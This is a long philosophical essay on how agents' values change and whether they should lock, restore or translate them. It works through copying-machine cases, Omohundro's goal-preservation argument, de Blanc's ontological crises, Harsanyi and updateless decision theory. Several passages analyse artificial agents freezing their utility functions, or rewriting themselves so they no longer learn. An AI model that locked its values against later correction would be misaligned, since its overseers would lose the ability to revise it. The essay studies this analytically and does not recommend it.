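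Suppose someone offers the young pianist a post abroad. She knows that if she takes it, she will lose interest in performing and come to love gardens. By her present standard, the pianist's life is worth 10 and the gardener's life is worth 2, but by the standard she would have as a gardener, the gardener's life is worth 100. Whether she should take the post depends on which of the three ways of valuing the future she uses.

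| Way of valuing | Taking the post | Refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | 2 | 10 |

The ignorant calculation values taking the post at 10 because it assumes that she will keep practising the piano whatever she comes to want. If she relied on it, she might drift into a life she now rates at 2.

She can claim to be acting in her own interest whether she accepts or refuses, because calling her selfish does not settle what her interest is. She should refuse if it lies in getting what she now wants, and accept if it lies in being satisfied, whatever she then wants.

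Refusing is easier for the pianist to justify in one respect, because she only needs to compare 2 with 10, and both figures come from the same utility function. To justify accepting, she has to compare 100 in one function with 10 in another. The units of a utility function are arbitrary, because multiplying every number in it by ten leaves all the agent's choices the same. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by making every utility function run from 0 to 1, but that is a convention of their model, and the pianist's two sets of desires don't require it.

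If she finds a common scale, she faces the chess agent's temptation. Gardening may satisfy her more than the piano, but a drug that left her content to sit in an empty room might satisfy her completely. Most people would not think the drug served her interests. She could say satisfaction counts only if it comes from desires she formed in the right way, but then she cares about more than satisfaction.

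Someone who wants above all to be satisfied is not a counterexample to Omohundro's argument. Her final goal is satisfaction, and playing the piano is one means to it. When she gives up the piano, she keeps her final goal, just as the chess robot keeps its goal when it drops a losing opening. But her goal refers to her own desires, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Many people probably care to some degree about both satisfaction and their present standards. If the pianist gives satisfaction a weight of w and her present standard a weight of 1 − w, the post is worth 100w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 98w. Refusing is worth 10 on either standard. She should accept if w is more than about 0.08, so a slight concern for satisfaction is enough when the expected satisfaction is this large.

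Bostrom gives the everyday example of deciding to have a child. People may expect to love the child for its own sake even if they do not particularly like children now. He suggests that they may already want to become someone who cares in that way, or may want the experience and social role of a parent, which involve that change of goals. The same could be true of the pianist. If she now values living abroad as a settled, unambitious person at 9, and she left this out when she rated the gardener's life at 2, the post is worth 11 by her present values. She should then take it without giving weight to what she will want later.

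He also thinks that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what their values are. This counts against locking, because a person who locked in a mistaken account of her values would do worse by her own standards. She could instead lock in the aim of acting on her real values, whatever they are, and stay free to revise her account of them. That would protect her from the mistake, but if she were very unsure of her values, she would have locked in very little.

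### Freezing values that contain the word "I"

Copying does not threaten the chess robot's goals. Omohundro lists replication among the ways a system can protect itself, because each copy promotes the same utility function and losing one matters less if others remain. But copying can work against the egoist's wishes, even though the machine preserves his utility function perfectly. Each copy wants "my pleasure", just as he did, so a copy choosing between one unit of pleasure for himself and two for the other copy will take the one, which the egoist did not want him to do.

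An indexically selfish agent can't protect its aims by preserving the words that state them. The evening before he is copied, the egoist ranks the possible outcomes, and he wants both copies to act on that ranking. So he has to restate his values without the word "I", as concern for whoever wakes in the red room and whoever wakes in the blue room. He therefore has a reason to rewrite his utility function, based on the same argument that gives a chess robot a reason to leave its own unchanged.

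*Where do selfish values come from?* concludes that an agent of the narrowing design, which stops caring about anyone who has not shared its observations, would decide that it could best serve its current values by writing a static copy of them into itself. It would then become an agent of the fixed design. Everitt and colleagues describe the same pressure on agents that learn their values. A realistic agent whose original utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

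What the agent ends up caring about then depends on when it makes the static copy. Let r be how well things go for the man in the red room and b how well they go for the man in the blue room. Suppose the man in the red room chooses.

| When he freezes his values | What he then cares about | Worth of keeping | Worth of giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evening before | r + b | 1 | 2 |
| After the copying, with his eyes still closed | r + b | 1 | 2 |
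| After he sees that the room is red | r | 1 | 0 |

He gives if he freezes his values the evening before. If he waits until he has seen the red walls, he keeps, and the man in the blue room will meanwhile have frozen his own concern for b. Copying alone makes no difference, because under the narrowing design the agent's concern shrinks only when he opens his eyes.

A late freeze still has some use. If the man in the red room expects to enter the machine again next week, freezing his values today ensures that his two successors will care about each other, if his description covers them both. But it doesn't restore his concern for the man in the blue room. Timing matters in the same way in counterfactual mugging. An agent that freezes its values before Omega tosses the coin will pay, and one that freezes them after hearing "tails" will refuse, although it will still pay in games whose coins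 Omega has not yet tossed.

### An arbitrary moment

These examples suggest an objection. Suppose the egoist plans to freeze his values in the evening, but the technician goes home early and the procedure has to wait until morning. The two men who wake will each freeze a concern for himself alone, and they will be rivals permanently. It is hard to believe that an accident of scheduling should decide whom a person cares about for the rest of his life.

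A defender of locking can reply that the agent always has some present values and can use them to work out what it would lose by waiting, so it never has to choose a moment from a neutral position. In the evening, the egoist expects the two men to get two units of pleasure between them if he freezes his values now and one if he waits, so he has a reason to insist that the technician stay.

This explains why an agent should lock its values as soon as it can, but the values it locks are still partly an accident. If the egoist is an agent of the narrowing design, his values that evening result from the earlier observations that led him to stop caring about other people. The evening is a better time to lock them than the morning only by the values he holds that evening. In the morning, the man in the red room has no wish to care about the man in the blue room again, unless he comes to think that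 losing this concern was a mistake. If he does, he would do better to undo the mistake before locking his values, because locking them first would make it permanent.

### An unfamiliar kind of selfishness

Dai raised a different worry in an exchange about functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT. Someone suggested that an indexically selfish person could commit to UDT from now on by adopting a utility function in which the only people who matter are those who have found themselves in his situation. Dai saw nothing wrong with the reasoning, but replied that such a person would no longer be indexically selfish. He would be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and might reasonably want to think about it for much longer before committing. Dai added that the person probably couldn't make the commitment binding without futuristic technology.

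Such selfishness might understandably seem alien. Suppose the man in the red room freezes his concern on "the man whom the machine's register lists as number one", because the clerk has told him he is that man. Years later, he learns that the clerk misread the register and that he is number two. An ordinary egoist would go on looking after himself, but the man with frozen values would start working for number one's benefit. He would put up with his own toothache to spare number one a milder pain.

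Freezing his values in the evening avoids this mistake, because the description covers both men. But he will then care about the other man's toothache as much as his own. He may still be indifferent to everyone else, but few people would call him selfish in the usual sense.

One reply is that the egoist wanted to change because he expected it to bring about outcomes he prefers. If he cares only about outcomes, the strangeness of his new values should not trouble him. This is a fair answer to someone who merely dislikes the idea, but Dai's suggestion that the person should take his time is harder to dismiss. A mistaken freeze could leave him worse off in every later choice, whereas if he waits, his two successors lose only one unit of pleasure between them for each choice like the one in the copying case.

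The egoist may also be able to get the benefit while leaving his values as they are, if he can sign a contract in the evening that forces the chooser to hand over the two units. Such a contract covers only the conflicts he foresees, so an agent that expects many unforeseen ones has more reason to freeze its values. For a single visit to the machine, the contract seems the better choice.

### When the description stops referring

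An agent that has locked its values can also find that they no longer apply to the world as it understands it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers agents whose goals depend on an ontology, the set of things and states an agent uses to model its surroundings. An agent that knows only classical physics might want to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it can't tell which states achieve its goal, even though its utility function hasn't changed. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

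Selfish values are open to the same problem. Dai, in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), suggests that people can be selfish simply because their everyday model of the world contains an object labelled "SELF", which they treat differently from other objects. An agent that modelled the world as particles would have no such label, so it would have to inherit or learn a detailed description of itself. Dai thinks people cope with modern physics by keeping their everyday model and consulting physics only where it helps. He doubts this would still work if people someday had vast numbers of copies running on different kinds of hardware, or had merged into group minds without clear boundaries. If the egoist locks in a concern for "the man in the red room" and that man later merges with six others, his locked values may not determine whom he should look after.

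De Blanc proposes translating the old goal into the new ontology. Let U be a utility function over the states of the old model, and let φ map each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to several with different probabilities. The agent can then value a new state s at U(φ(s)), averaging over the old states, weighted by probability, if φ gives several. To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let the agent use either model to reproduce the other's predictions. He measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and chooses the maps that minimize the total.

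De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program started from random maps and gradually improved them. In the best of ten runs, it matched the new right-hand end to the old one, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as one would expect.

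The goal survives cleanly because the ends of the corridor differ from the other positions. Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second position from the left. De Blanc's map matches the new second position to the old second position, but it splits the new middle position almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal would then assign a value of 1 to the second position and about 0.5 to the middle one, although the original goal gave no position partial value. A selfish agent that used such a method after copying or merging might end up giving partial weight to several people. That may be sensible, but it would result from the translation method, not from anything the agent had locked in.

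An agent could lock in the translation method along with its values. De Blanc considers a similar approach, in which a programmer defines the utility function over one ontology and has it translated into all the others before switching the agent on. But the programmer would have to specify the other ontologies in advance, and de Blanc says his method is ad hoc, works only for a certain class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. Dai allows that perhaps no translation is principled enough to satisfy people who dislike moral arbitrariness.

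De Blanc notes that an agent can avoid ontological crises altogether if its utility function is defined over its own inputs, as AIXI's is. The possible sequences of inputs stay the same however much the agent's model of physics changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent usually care about the world outside it, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal that stands in for that world. A selfish agent might not mind. But this is the perceptual design again, and in the copying machine case a chooser with that design keeps the unit for himself.

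## Going back to earlier values

Once the man in the red room has opened his eyes, locking his values can only preserve his concern for himself. If he thinks he should still care about the man in the blue room, he has to restore the concern he lost. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai calls this rewinding. A person might decide that he was wrong to let his observations change his values, and restore the earlier ones.

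If the man went back to his earlier values, he would still know everything he knows now, including that his room is red and that the choice is his. But he would no longer treat these facts as a reason to care only about himself.

### Whether the narrowing was a mistake

The evening before, the man cared equally about the two people who would wake. Since then, he has learned only the colour of his walls. The man in the blue room remembers the same childhood, feels pleasure and pain just as keenly, and is just as much a continuation of the man who lay down in the machine. If the colour of a wall is no reason to stop caring about someone, then he had no reason to stop caring about the man in the blue room, and he should correct this mistake by caring about both equally again.

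An egoist can answer that the man did have a reason. Suppose a traveller sees two identical suitcases in a station and knows that one is hers. It makes sense for her to guard both until she can read the labels, and then only her own. The man may likewise have cared about both people only because he might turn out to be either. One of Dai's readers understood selfishness this way, as the aim of benefiting an individual whose identity the agent gradually discovers. If that is right, the man's values never changed, so he has no earlier values to restore.

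The comparison works well for the minute before he opens his eyes, when he is already in one of the rooms and doesn't know which, but less well for the evening before. One of the suitcases belonged to the traveller all along, whereas that evening neither of the two future men had a better claim to be him. So his concern for both men was more than a precaution he took because he lacked information.

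Another reader of Dai's post wondered whether people have selfish values at all. Perhaps they only assume, without noticing, that other people's experiences are less real than their own. In that case they could become less selfish by correcting a false belief, without going back to any earlier values. The reader doubted that the question could be settled by neuroscience alone, because deciding which findings would support each description already involves a moral judgement.

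### Judging by present values or by a wider standard

Dai contrasts how an artificial agent would approach this question with how a person might. Suppose an agent of the narrowing design has seen the red walls and is about to choose. It scores each change it could make to itself by its present utility function, which counts only its own pleasure. If it freezes its values, it will keep the unit, which is worth 1. If it reverts, it will give the two units away, which is worth 0. So it freezes its values. How it came to have its present utility function makes no difference, because the calculation doesn't measure whether it ought to have that function.

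A person could do the same calculation and then ask whether he ought to care only about himself. Dai does not claim to know what standard the person would use. That standard can't just be his present ranking of outcomes, because that ranking already favours keeping the unit.

A sceptic might say that the person has this wider standard now, so he is still judging by his present values, just more of them. Bostrom's example of an agent that wants to become compassionate has the same structure. On this view, an artificial agent could also go back to its earlier values if its utility function included a wish to have justified values. But its designer would have to state that wish in terms a program could apply, and people who ask whether their values are right usually can't say what would make them right.

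The wider standard might also favour selfishness. Many people have thought carefully about this and concluded that it is acceptable to care most about themselves. Being able to question his values gives the man in the red room a way to return to his earlier values, but he still needs a reason to do so.

By his present values, the man in the red room loses if he reverts, and he can lose more if the man in the blue room stays selfish. When both men face the same choice, each does better if both revert than if neither does. But if only the man in the red room reverts, he ends up with nothing and the man in the blue room has three units. With his restored values he won't regret this, because three units between them is better than the two they would have had if neither had reverted. That isn't much of an argument for reverting, though, because Omohundro's book-loving agent wouldn't regret the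 burnt books either once the arsonist had changed its goal.

### How far back to go

Under the narrowing design, an agent that has observed o₁, …, oₜ counts only the individuals who have observed the same things. When the agent reverts to earlier values, it removes observations from this list, starting with the latest. Each removal makes the condition for being counted easier to meet, so everyone already counted still counts, and others may be added.

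If the man removes only the red walls, both copies count. If he removes everything since the first week of his life, he counts everyone whose first week felt exactly like his. If he removes the very first observation as well, the list is empty and everyone meets the condition. His utility function is then

U₀(h) = the sum, over every individual in h, of how well that individual's life goes.

He still counts his own life, but he gives it the same weight as anyone else's, so he is no longer selfish. In the table, the chooser from the copying case has a new third option, which is to give a stranger three units of pleasure.

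| How far he reverts | Who counts | Keeping one unit | Giving two to the other copy | Giving three to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Himself | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| To just before he opened his eyes | Both copies | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| To before his first observation | Everyone | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An egoist who wants only to end the conflict between his copies would stop at the middle row. But he got that far by arguing that a fact such as the colour of his walls is no reason to stop caring about someone, and he could say the same about being born in one house rather than the one next door. He might reply that he has to live with the other copy and not with the stranger, but that only makes it convenient to stop there. It doesn't show that the earlier narrowing was justified. Most of the other stopping points look worse. For example, it would be strange to care especially about people because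 their first week of life felt like one's own.

### A weighted sum of selfish utilities

Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions*, describes two copies of a program that tries to gain resources. If they run in the same environment, each will try to bring the resources under its own control, so they push the world in different directions. A LessWrong author who writes as cousin_it replied that this could happen only if the agents weren't very smart. A very smart agent would modify itself as soon as it started, before it observed anything. It would adopt a weighted sum of the selfish utilities of all its copies, in which the weight of each copy is the prior chance of being that copy:

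U = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ.

In the copying case, each man has a weight of one half, so keeping is again worth 0.5 and giving is worth 1. The evening before, these figures were expectations, and they stopped applying when the chooser found out who he was. Here they come from a fixed utility function that both copies share, so the chooser gives the two units even though he knows he will get none of them.

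Self-interest alone gives the agent reason to adopt this function if it acts early enough, because before it has observed anything, the weighted sum is its expected selfish utility. Once it has seen the red walls, its expected selfish utility depends only on what happens to the man in the red room. It could still return to the weighted sum, but only for a reason other than self-interest.

Skalse replied that cousin_it's argument applied to any two agents with different preferences, not only to copies, since such agents have an incentive to cooperate if enforcing the agreement takes fewer resources than fighting. By the same reasoning, very intelligent agents with different utility functions would be rare in general. cousin_it answered that agents with identical code reason identically until they observe something, so a copy doesn't have to work out what a different kind of agent would agree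 to, a problem that cousin_it thought nobody could yet formalise.

### Harsanyi's equal chance

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar calculation in 1953 and 1955 to argue for utilitarianism. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, imagines a man who prefers capitalism because he is a millionaire under it and would be a badly paid official under socialism. That is a preference based on self-interest. If the man chose as though he had the same chance of occupying any position in either society, his preference would be a moral judgement. For a society of n people with utilities U₁, …, Uₙ, his expected utility would be

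(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) ÷ n,

which is the average utility in the society. A rational person choosing in this way would therefore be an average utilitarian. In a passage from 1955 quoted in the forum post *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he claimed that this follows "without any additional ethical postulates".

For two copies with equal chances, Harsanyi's formula is the same as cousin_it's. But cousin_it's agent doesn't know which copy it is, whereas Harsanyi's millionaire may know exactly how rich he is and only has to disregard it. Harsanyi thinks that people have moral preferences as well as the personal preferences that guide their everyday behaviour, so the millionaire could accept the average as the right moral measure and go on looking after himself. cousin_it's agent gives up its personal preferences altogether. Harsanyi's argument therefore gives the man in the red room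 a way to judge impartially between the two copies, but he would need a further argument to show that this judgement should be his only aim.

Harsanyi also has to compare people with different tastes. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, points out that Harsanyi's chooser must imagine having another person's tastes as well as that person's place in society. Choosers can all arrive at the same average only if they rank these combinations in the same way, and they may not. For example, a rich, worried banker might prefer to be a poor, lighthearted shoemaker, while the shoemaker would prefer to be the banker, so the two would arrive at different averages.

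Exact copies avoid this difficulty at first. The economist William Vickrey published a version of the argument in 1945 that, as Mongin reconstructs it, works only if everyone has the same preferences about risk. A whole society is unlikely to meet that condition, but two copies who have just woken from the same machine do. Their preferences about risk may come to differ once their lives diverge.

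The choice between an average and a sum matters too. Harsanyi notes that they rank options the same way whenever the number of people is fixed, and he prefers the average when it isn't. Suppose the egoist can stay as he is and enjoy 10 units of pleasure, or be copied into two men who enjoy 6 each. If he gives each man's pleasure a weight of ½, copying is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 6 = 6, so he declines. If he reverts under the narrowing design, he adds the pleasures without weighting them and gets 12, so he accepts. Two agents that both claimed to have returned to their original values could therefore disagree about whether to use the machine.

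### Where the weights come from

Mongin divides Harsanyi's defence of equal chances into two steps, first from impartiality to ignorance of one's position, and then from ignorance to equal chances. Mongin finds neither step logically compelling. The second relies on the old and much-disputed principle that someone who knows nothing about the alternatives should treat them as equally likely. The philosopher John Rawls started from similar ignorance but refused to use probabilities, and judged societies by their worst-off position. In the copying case, one of the two men gets nothing whatever the chooser does, so Rawls's rule alone gives no reason to prefer giving.

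Two copies who are certain to exist seem to deserve equal weights. The weights are harder to set when the number of copies is uncertain, as with the machine that creates one woman if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. The weights of the three possible women then depend on whether the agent uses self-sampling or self-indication. Suppose the agent must choose in advance between 3 units of pleasure for the woman in the heads world and 2 units for each woman in the tails world.

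| | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units for the one woman if heads | ½ × 3 = 1.5 | ⅓ × 3 = 1 |
| 2 units for each of the two women if tails | ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1 | ⅓ × 2 + ⅓ × 2 ≈ 1.33 |

The agent's choice depends on which weights it uses, and wanting to be impartial does not determine which weights it should pick. If it adopts one set of weights at the start and keeps it, that prior becomes a permanent part of its values.

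### Agents that start too late

Chris van Merwijk raised three difficulties for cousin_it's proposal in the same discussion. An agent may have to observe things before it can modify itself, for example because it can only reprogram itself with some external device. It may not know that it has copies, and its design may not allow the change. For example, two human sociopaths who wanted to adopt a weighted average of their utility functions couldn't do so without major changes to their brains. cousin_it replied that the claim was mostly about idealized agents that follow UDT, not about humans.

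An agent that first had to find a device for changing its utility function could still use it later to install the one it would have chosen at the start. By then it no longer has a selfish reason to do this, so it would have to think its narrower concern is a mistake. An agent that learns late about its copies is in a similar position. If its original prior gave no weight to being anyone else, going back to that prior will not make it care about its copies, and it would have to work out what weights it should have used.

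Humans face a more basic problem, because they may have no impartial starting point to go back to. One reader of Dai's post sketched how self-concern might develop in childhood. An infant first has to form the idea of a person, then learns concern for itself and for others at different rates, depending on how strongly it shares other people's feelings. If this is roughly right, a newborn does not care about everyone equally, because it does not yet know that there are other people to care about. An adult who adopted U₀ would be taking up a moral ideal for the first time, and would have to defend it as an ideal.

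### Why an earlier self should have a say

The pianist who has come to prefer gardening could also wonder whether to go back to preferring the piano. Unlike the copied man, she would be restoring an earlier idea of what makes her life good, and that idea isn't better just because she held it earlier. A nine-year-old may want never to kiss anyone, but few adults would want to be bound by what they wanted at nine. They know much more now, including what it is like to be an adult.

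The man in the red room also knows more than he did the evening before, but he has learned nothing from the colour of his walls about how much the other man's pleasure is worth. People do learn something about the value of kissing as they grow up. The pianist's case lies between these, because she may have learned what a performer's life is really like, or she may just have got tired of it.

Even for the copied man, the earlier self has authority because he was impartial between the two copies, not because he came first. If a different man woke up caring only about himself, and came to care equally about his copy after living with him for a year, the argument for the man in the red room returning to his earlier values would be an argument for this man keeping his current ones. The pianist was not impartial between music and gardens at twenty-five. To find an earlier self who was, she would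 have to go back to when she was a small child with no opinion about either.

Some philosophers deny that earlier selves have any special authority. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni defends time-slice rationality, the view that a person's selves at different times are no more a single decision-maker than she and other people are. The pianist could still take her younger self's advice if she thought it was good, as she might take a friend's.

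Reverting is more plausible when something has altered a person's values without giving her any reason to change her mind. For example, a head injury might leave a devoted father indifferent to his children, a gambler might come to want nothing except the next bet, or a cult recruit who has been kept awake for a week might long to hand over her savings. None of them has discovered that their old concerns were mistaken, and those concerns had probably survived years of experience and thought. If the gambler hates his craving, his present values already give him a reason to go back. But the father and the recruit may be content with their new values. If they judge only by what they now want, they will refuse to go back, so their recovery may depend on doubts about those wants, instructions they left beforehand, or other people.

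A bad cause doesn't prove that the resulting values are bad. A serious illness can make a harsh man gentle without giving him any argument for gentleness, and he would be foolish to turn harsh again just because no argument changed him. His old values probably came largely from his upbringing, which may not have given him many arguments either. Knowing how he changed gives him grounds to examine both sets of values, but he still has to decide which is better. He also doesn't have to restore all of his old values. A woman who leaves a cult after ten years can give up her devotion to its leader and keep the patience she learned there.

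## Keeping the values and changing the decision theory

The egoist could also keep his values and change how he decides. The man who wakes in the red room would still want the unit of pleasure for himself, but he would act on the plan that looked best the evening before. Economists and philosophers developed several versions of this idea for people who change their minds over time, well before anyone applied it to copies.

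### Planning for a later self who will disagree

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz asked how people should plan their spending if they will later weigh the future differently. Some people don't foresee this change and keep abandoning their plans. Strotz said that people who do foresee it can either precommit or choose the best plan that they will actually follow. In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended another option, resolute choice, in which an agent makes a plan and later carries it out because she made it, although nothing forces her to.

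A three-step version of the copying machine case shows how these approaches differ. First, the egoist decides whether to sign a contract that forces the chooser in the third step to give. The contract reduces each copy's pleasure by 0.1 units. Second, he decides whether to enter the machine or stay at home, where he would enjoy 0.7 units. Third, if he enters, one copy chooses between one unit for himself and two for the other copy. The last column of the table shows the value of each result to the egoist in the evening, when he gives each copy a weight of one half.

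| Approach | Contract | Machine | Chooser | Worth in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | Enters | Keeps | 0.5 |
| Planning around the chooser, with no contract on offer | – | Stays at home | – | 0.7 |
| Precommitment | Yes | Enters | Gives | 0.9 |
| Resolute choice | No | Enters | Gives | 1 |

The naive egoist enters because he wrongly assumes the chooser will give. The resolute egoist does best because he gets the result he wants without paying for the contract.

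Resolute choice is easiest to defend when the later self gains from it too. Suppose a woman would like to go to a party and leave at ten, but knows that at ten she will want to stay until three. If she can't rely on herself to leave, she will stay at home. Even at ten she would rather leave the party than have missed it, so her resolve serves her later self as well. The chooser, however, ends up worse off if he gives, because he gets nothing and would have had 0.7 units if the egoist had stayed at home.

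The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* mainly discusses people whose choices over time badly serve their own large-scale, continuing concerns. It sets aside anyone who has changed so much that she no longer has such concerns, and grants that her choices may inevitably conflict. The party-goer has continuing concerns, such as her health. The egoist and the chooser both want "my pleasure", but after the copying that phrase no longer refers to a single concern they share. Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* presents updateless reasoning as something like cooperation with one's past self. But a selfish chooser would need a reason to cooperate with a past self who can no longer do anything for him.

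### Choosing to become less self-interested

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man whose car breaks down in the desert at night. A passing driver will take him home if he promises to pay her a reward when they arrive. But he always does what is best for himself, and he can't lie convincingly. Once he is home, paying will only cost him money, so he can't honestly promise to pay, and she leaves him there. He would have done better to be someone who keeps promises at his own expense.

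Parfit concluded that it can be rational, by the standard of self-interest, to acquire a disposition to act against self-interest. He did not think this made the later acts rational by that standard. If the man could take a pill that made him keep his word, it would be rational for him to take it, but paying the driver afterwards would still be irrational.

In 1986, David Gauthier drew a stronger conclusion. He compared people who always maximise their own gain to people who keep fair agreements with anyone disposed to do the same. If people can tell each other's dispositions well enough, the second group benefits from agreements that nobody would offer the first. A self-interested person therefore has reason to join the second group. Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, so the man who pays the driver acts rationally.

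Gauthier and Parfit would both let the egoist turn himself into someone who gives, but they disagree about whether the chooser can regard giving as rational. On Gauthier's view he can, even if he still wants the two units for himself. On Parfit's view, a self-interested chooser who stops to think will see that giving is a mistake by his own standard, so the egoist has to make sure that thinking won't change the chooser's mind. Gauthier's argument is also weaker here than in the desert case, where the man gets home because he is disposed to pay. The chooser exists only because of the copying and gains nothing from being disposed to give.

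### What a causal decision theorist would become

A CDT agent that can rewrite itself chooses its new decision rule based on what the rewriting will cause. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a LessWrong post by Beluga, notes that such an agent will adopt UDT if it expects to face games like counterfactual mugging, provided that the predictions in those games have not yet been made.

Suppose the agent rewrites itself at noon on Monday. On Tuesday its successor will play Newcomb's problem twice, with a possible $1,000,000 in each closed box and $1,000 in each open one. The predictor in the first game scanned the agent at 11 a.m. on Monday, and the predictor in the second will scan it at 1 p.m. The agent makes its successor take both boxes in the first game, because the rewrite can't affect a scan that has already happened. If the predictor foresaw this, the closed box is empty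 and the successor gets $1,000. The rewrite can affect the second scan, so the agent makes its successor take only the closed box in that game, and the successor gets $1,000,000. An agent that had followed UDT all along would have taken only the closed box in both games and received $2,000,000.

The successor makes the same distinction between its copies. Suppose two copies can each keep one unit or give the other copy two units. If the agent makes the copy after noon, both will give, because the agent could foresee at noon that the rule it installed would govern both choices. But the agent may also have a twin, made last week, that runs the same program and rewrites itself at noon in the same way. According to CDT, neither twin's rewriting affects the other's, so each makes a successor that keeps its unit, and they end up with one unit each when they could have had two.

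An egoist who wants the chooser in Dai's copying case to give has to change more than his decision rule. Only one copy chooses, so that copy gains nothing by giving to the other, even if it fully understands how alike they are. The egoist has to build a successor that either counts the other copy's pleasure as a benefit or still acts on the ranking of outcomes he had in the evening, before the copying.

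### Why UDT can't follow the word "I"

UDT already evaluates choices from the earlier standpoint, so it might seem to be just what the egoist needs. *SUDT* (2014), a post by a LessWrong author called Benja, gives a version of UDT simple enough to state in one line. The agent has a prior probability P(ω) for each possible world ω. A policy π assigns an action to every situation in which the agent might have to choose, and o(ω, π) is the outcome of following that policy in world ω. The agent picks the policy with the highest value of

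the sum, over all worlds ω, of P(ω) × u(o(ω, π)).

What the agent observes determines which part of the policy it carries out. It doesn't change P or u.

UDT lets the agent care about its copies unequally. The utility function could be w₁r + w₂b, where r and b are the pleasures of the men in the red and blue rooms and the weights differ. But the weights have to stay the same whichever room the agent is in. A chooser in the red room keeps the unit only if w₁ is more than 2w₂, and a chooser in the blue room keeps it only if w₂ is more than 2w₁. Ordinary egoists would keep the unit in either room, but no two positive weights can meet both conditions. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, a chooser in the red room keeps the unit, because 0.7 is more than 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. A chooser in the blue room isn't selfish, because he gives the other man's pleasure more weight than his own. He gives the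 unit away, because 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 is more than 0.3.

One of Benja's readers tried to reintroduce the self by labelling outcomes "me" and "not me". In Benja's version of counterfactual mugging, a coin has a one in a thousand chance of landing heads. If it does, Omega tells the agent the result and asks it to choose between H and T. Omega will save humanity if the agent chooses H and destroy it if the agent chooses T. On tails, Omega predicts what the agent would have chosen on heads, then saves humanity if the prediction is T and destroys it if the prediction is H. Choosing T therefore saves humanity 999 times in a thousand. The reader pointed out that someone who knows the coin landed heads, and doesn't care about worlds he doesn't inhabit, should choose H.

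Benja agreed that a UDT agent with those values should choose H, because a decision theory isn't meant to settle what people should value. But he gave two reasons for not treating all worlds one has ruled out as equally good. When he imagined being a merely possible person whose choices affected the real world, he found he would still care what happened there. The approach also behaves oddly when an agent's choice determines whether it will exist, because the agent must then assign a utility to the worlds without it, and ordinary updating on evidence doesn't supply one.

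The reader's labels work only because the agent has to choose in only one situation. With two rooms, each man would write "me" beside a different person, and one utility function can't contain both sets of labels. In the same discussion, Dai wrote that he was no longer sure UDT handles counterfactual mugging correctly, since UDT is incompatible with selfishness, which seems closely related to the intuition in favour of H.

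An egoist who adopts UDT in the evening therefore comes very close to locking in the values he has then. The man in the red room gives up one unit whenever the other man would gain more than one, just as he would if he cared about both equally, though he may still say that he cares only about himself. Much of what people call updateless behaviour may simply be the behaviour of someone whose preferences don't change when he learns where he is. If so, keeping the values and changing the theory is not really a separate option in the copying case, because following the new theory means ignoring the chooser's new values.

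### Linked decisions

Armstrong proposes a theory that leaves more room for selfishness. He defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For example, if two identical agents believe they will decide alike, they reason the same way from this belief and do decide alike, so the linking is self-confirming. If they believe they will decide differently, they still reason the same way and decide alike, so the belief is false.

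An agent that follows anthropic decision theory (ADT) accepts a self-confirming linking between its decisions and those of any other agent that would also accept it. Given this linking, it maximises its own expected utility, using only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds. When two selfish copies can each keep one unit or give two units to the other, an ADT agent reasons that both will keep or both will give. It expects one unit from keeping and two from giving, so it gives, even if it doesn't care about the other copy.

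Armstrong compares this with a mystical brand that compels its bearers to cooperate with one another. A CDT agent would refuse the brand, because bearing it doesn't causally affect what the others do. But a common ancestor who cared about two such agents would want both to accept it. On the evening before the copying, the egoist is in that ancestor's position.

Linking can't help when only one copy chooses, because there is no second decision to link to the first. Armstrong has a separate principle of consistency that lets an agent commit to a future decision. But he exempts later selves with different preferences, among whom he counts selfish copies. A selfish ADT agent who knows he is the chooser therefore keeps the unit, and the egoist still has a reason to change him.

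When the agents differ, they may also disagree about how to divide what they gain by cooperating. Armstrong assumes that they have agreed on a way to do this and doesn't try to solve the problem himself. He therefore claims only that agents can gain by following ADT, not that it is the ideal decision theory.

### Agents with no earlier self

The people created by Nick Bostrom's incubator can't ask what they wanted the evening before, as the egoist can, because they didn't exist then. Like the machine in the Room 1 case, the incubator makes one person if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, each in one of two identical cells. But here everyone can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed *tails*, and nobody ever learns which cell she is in. How much should a selfish person pay for the ticket?

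According to *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, Armstrong's original answer was 50 cents. He argued that a selfish person should bet like an altruist who cares about the average welfare of everyone who exists. A dollar for each person raises utility by one for both kinds of agent, however many people there are, whereas an altruist who cares about the total would count two dollars on tails. If everyone pays x dollars for a ticket, the average-minded altruist expects

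½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x,

which is positive below ½.

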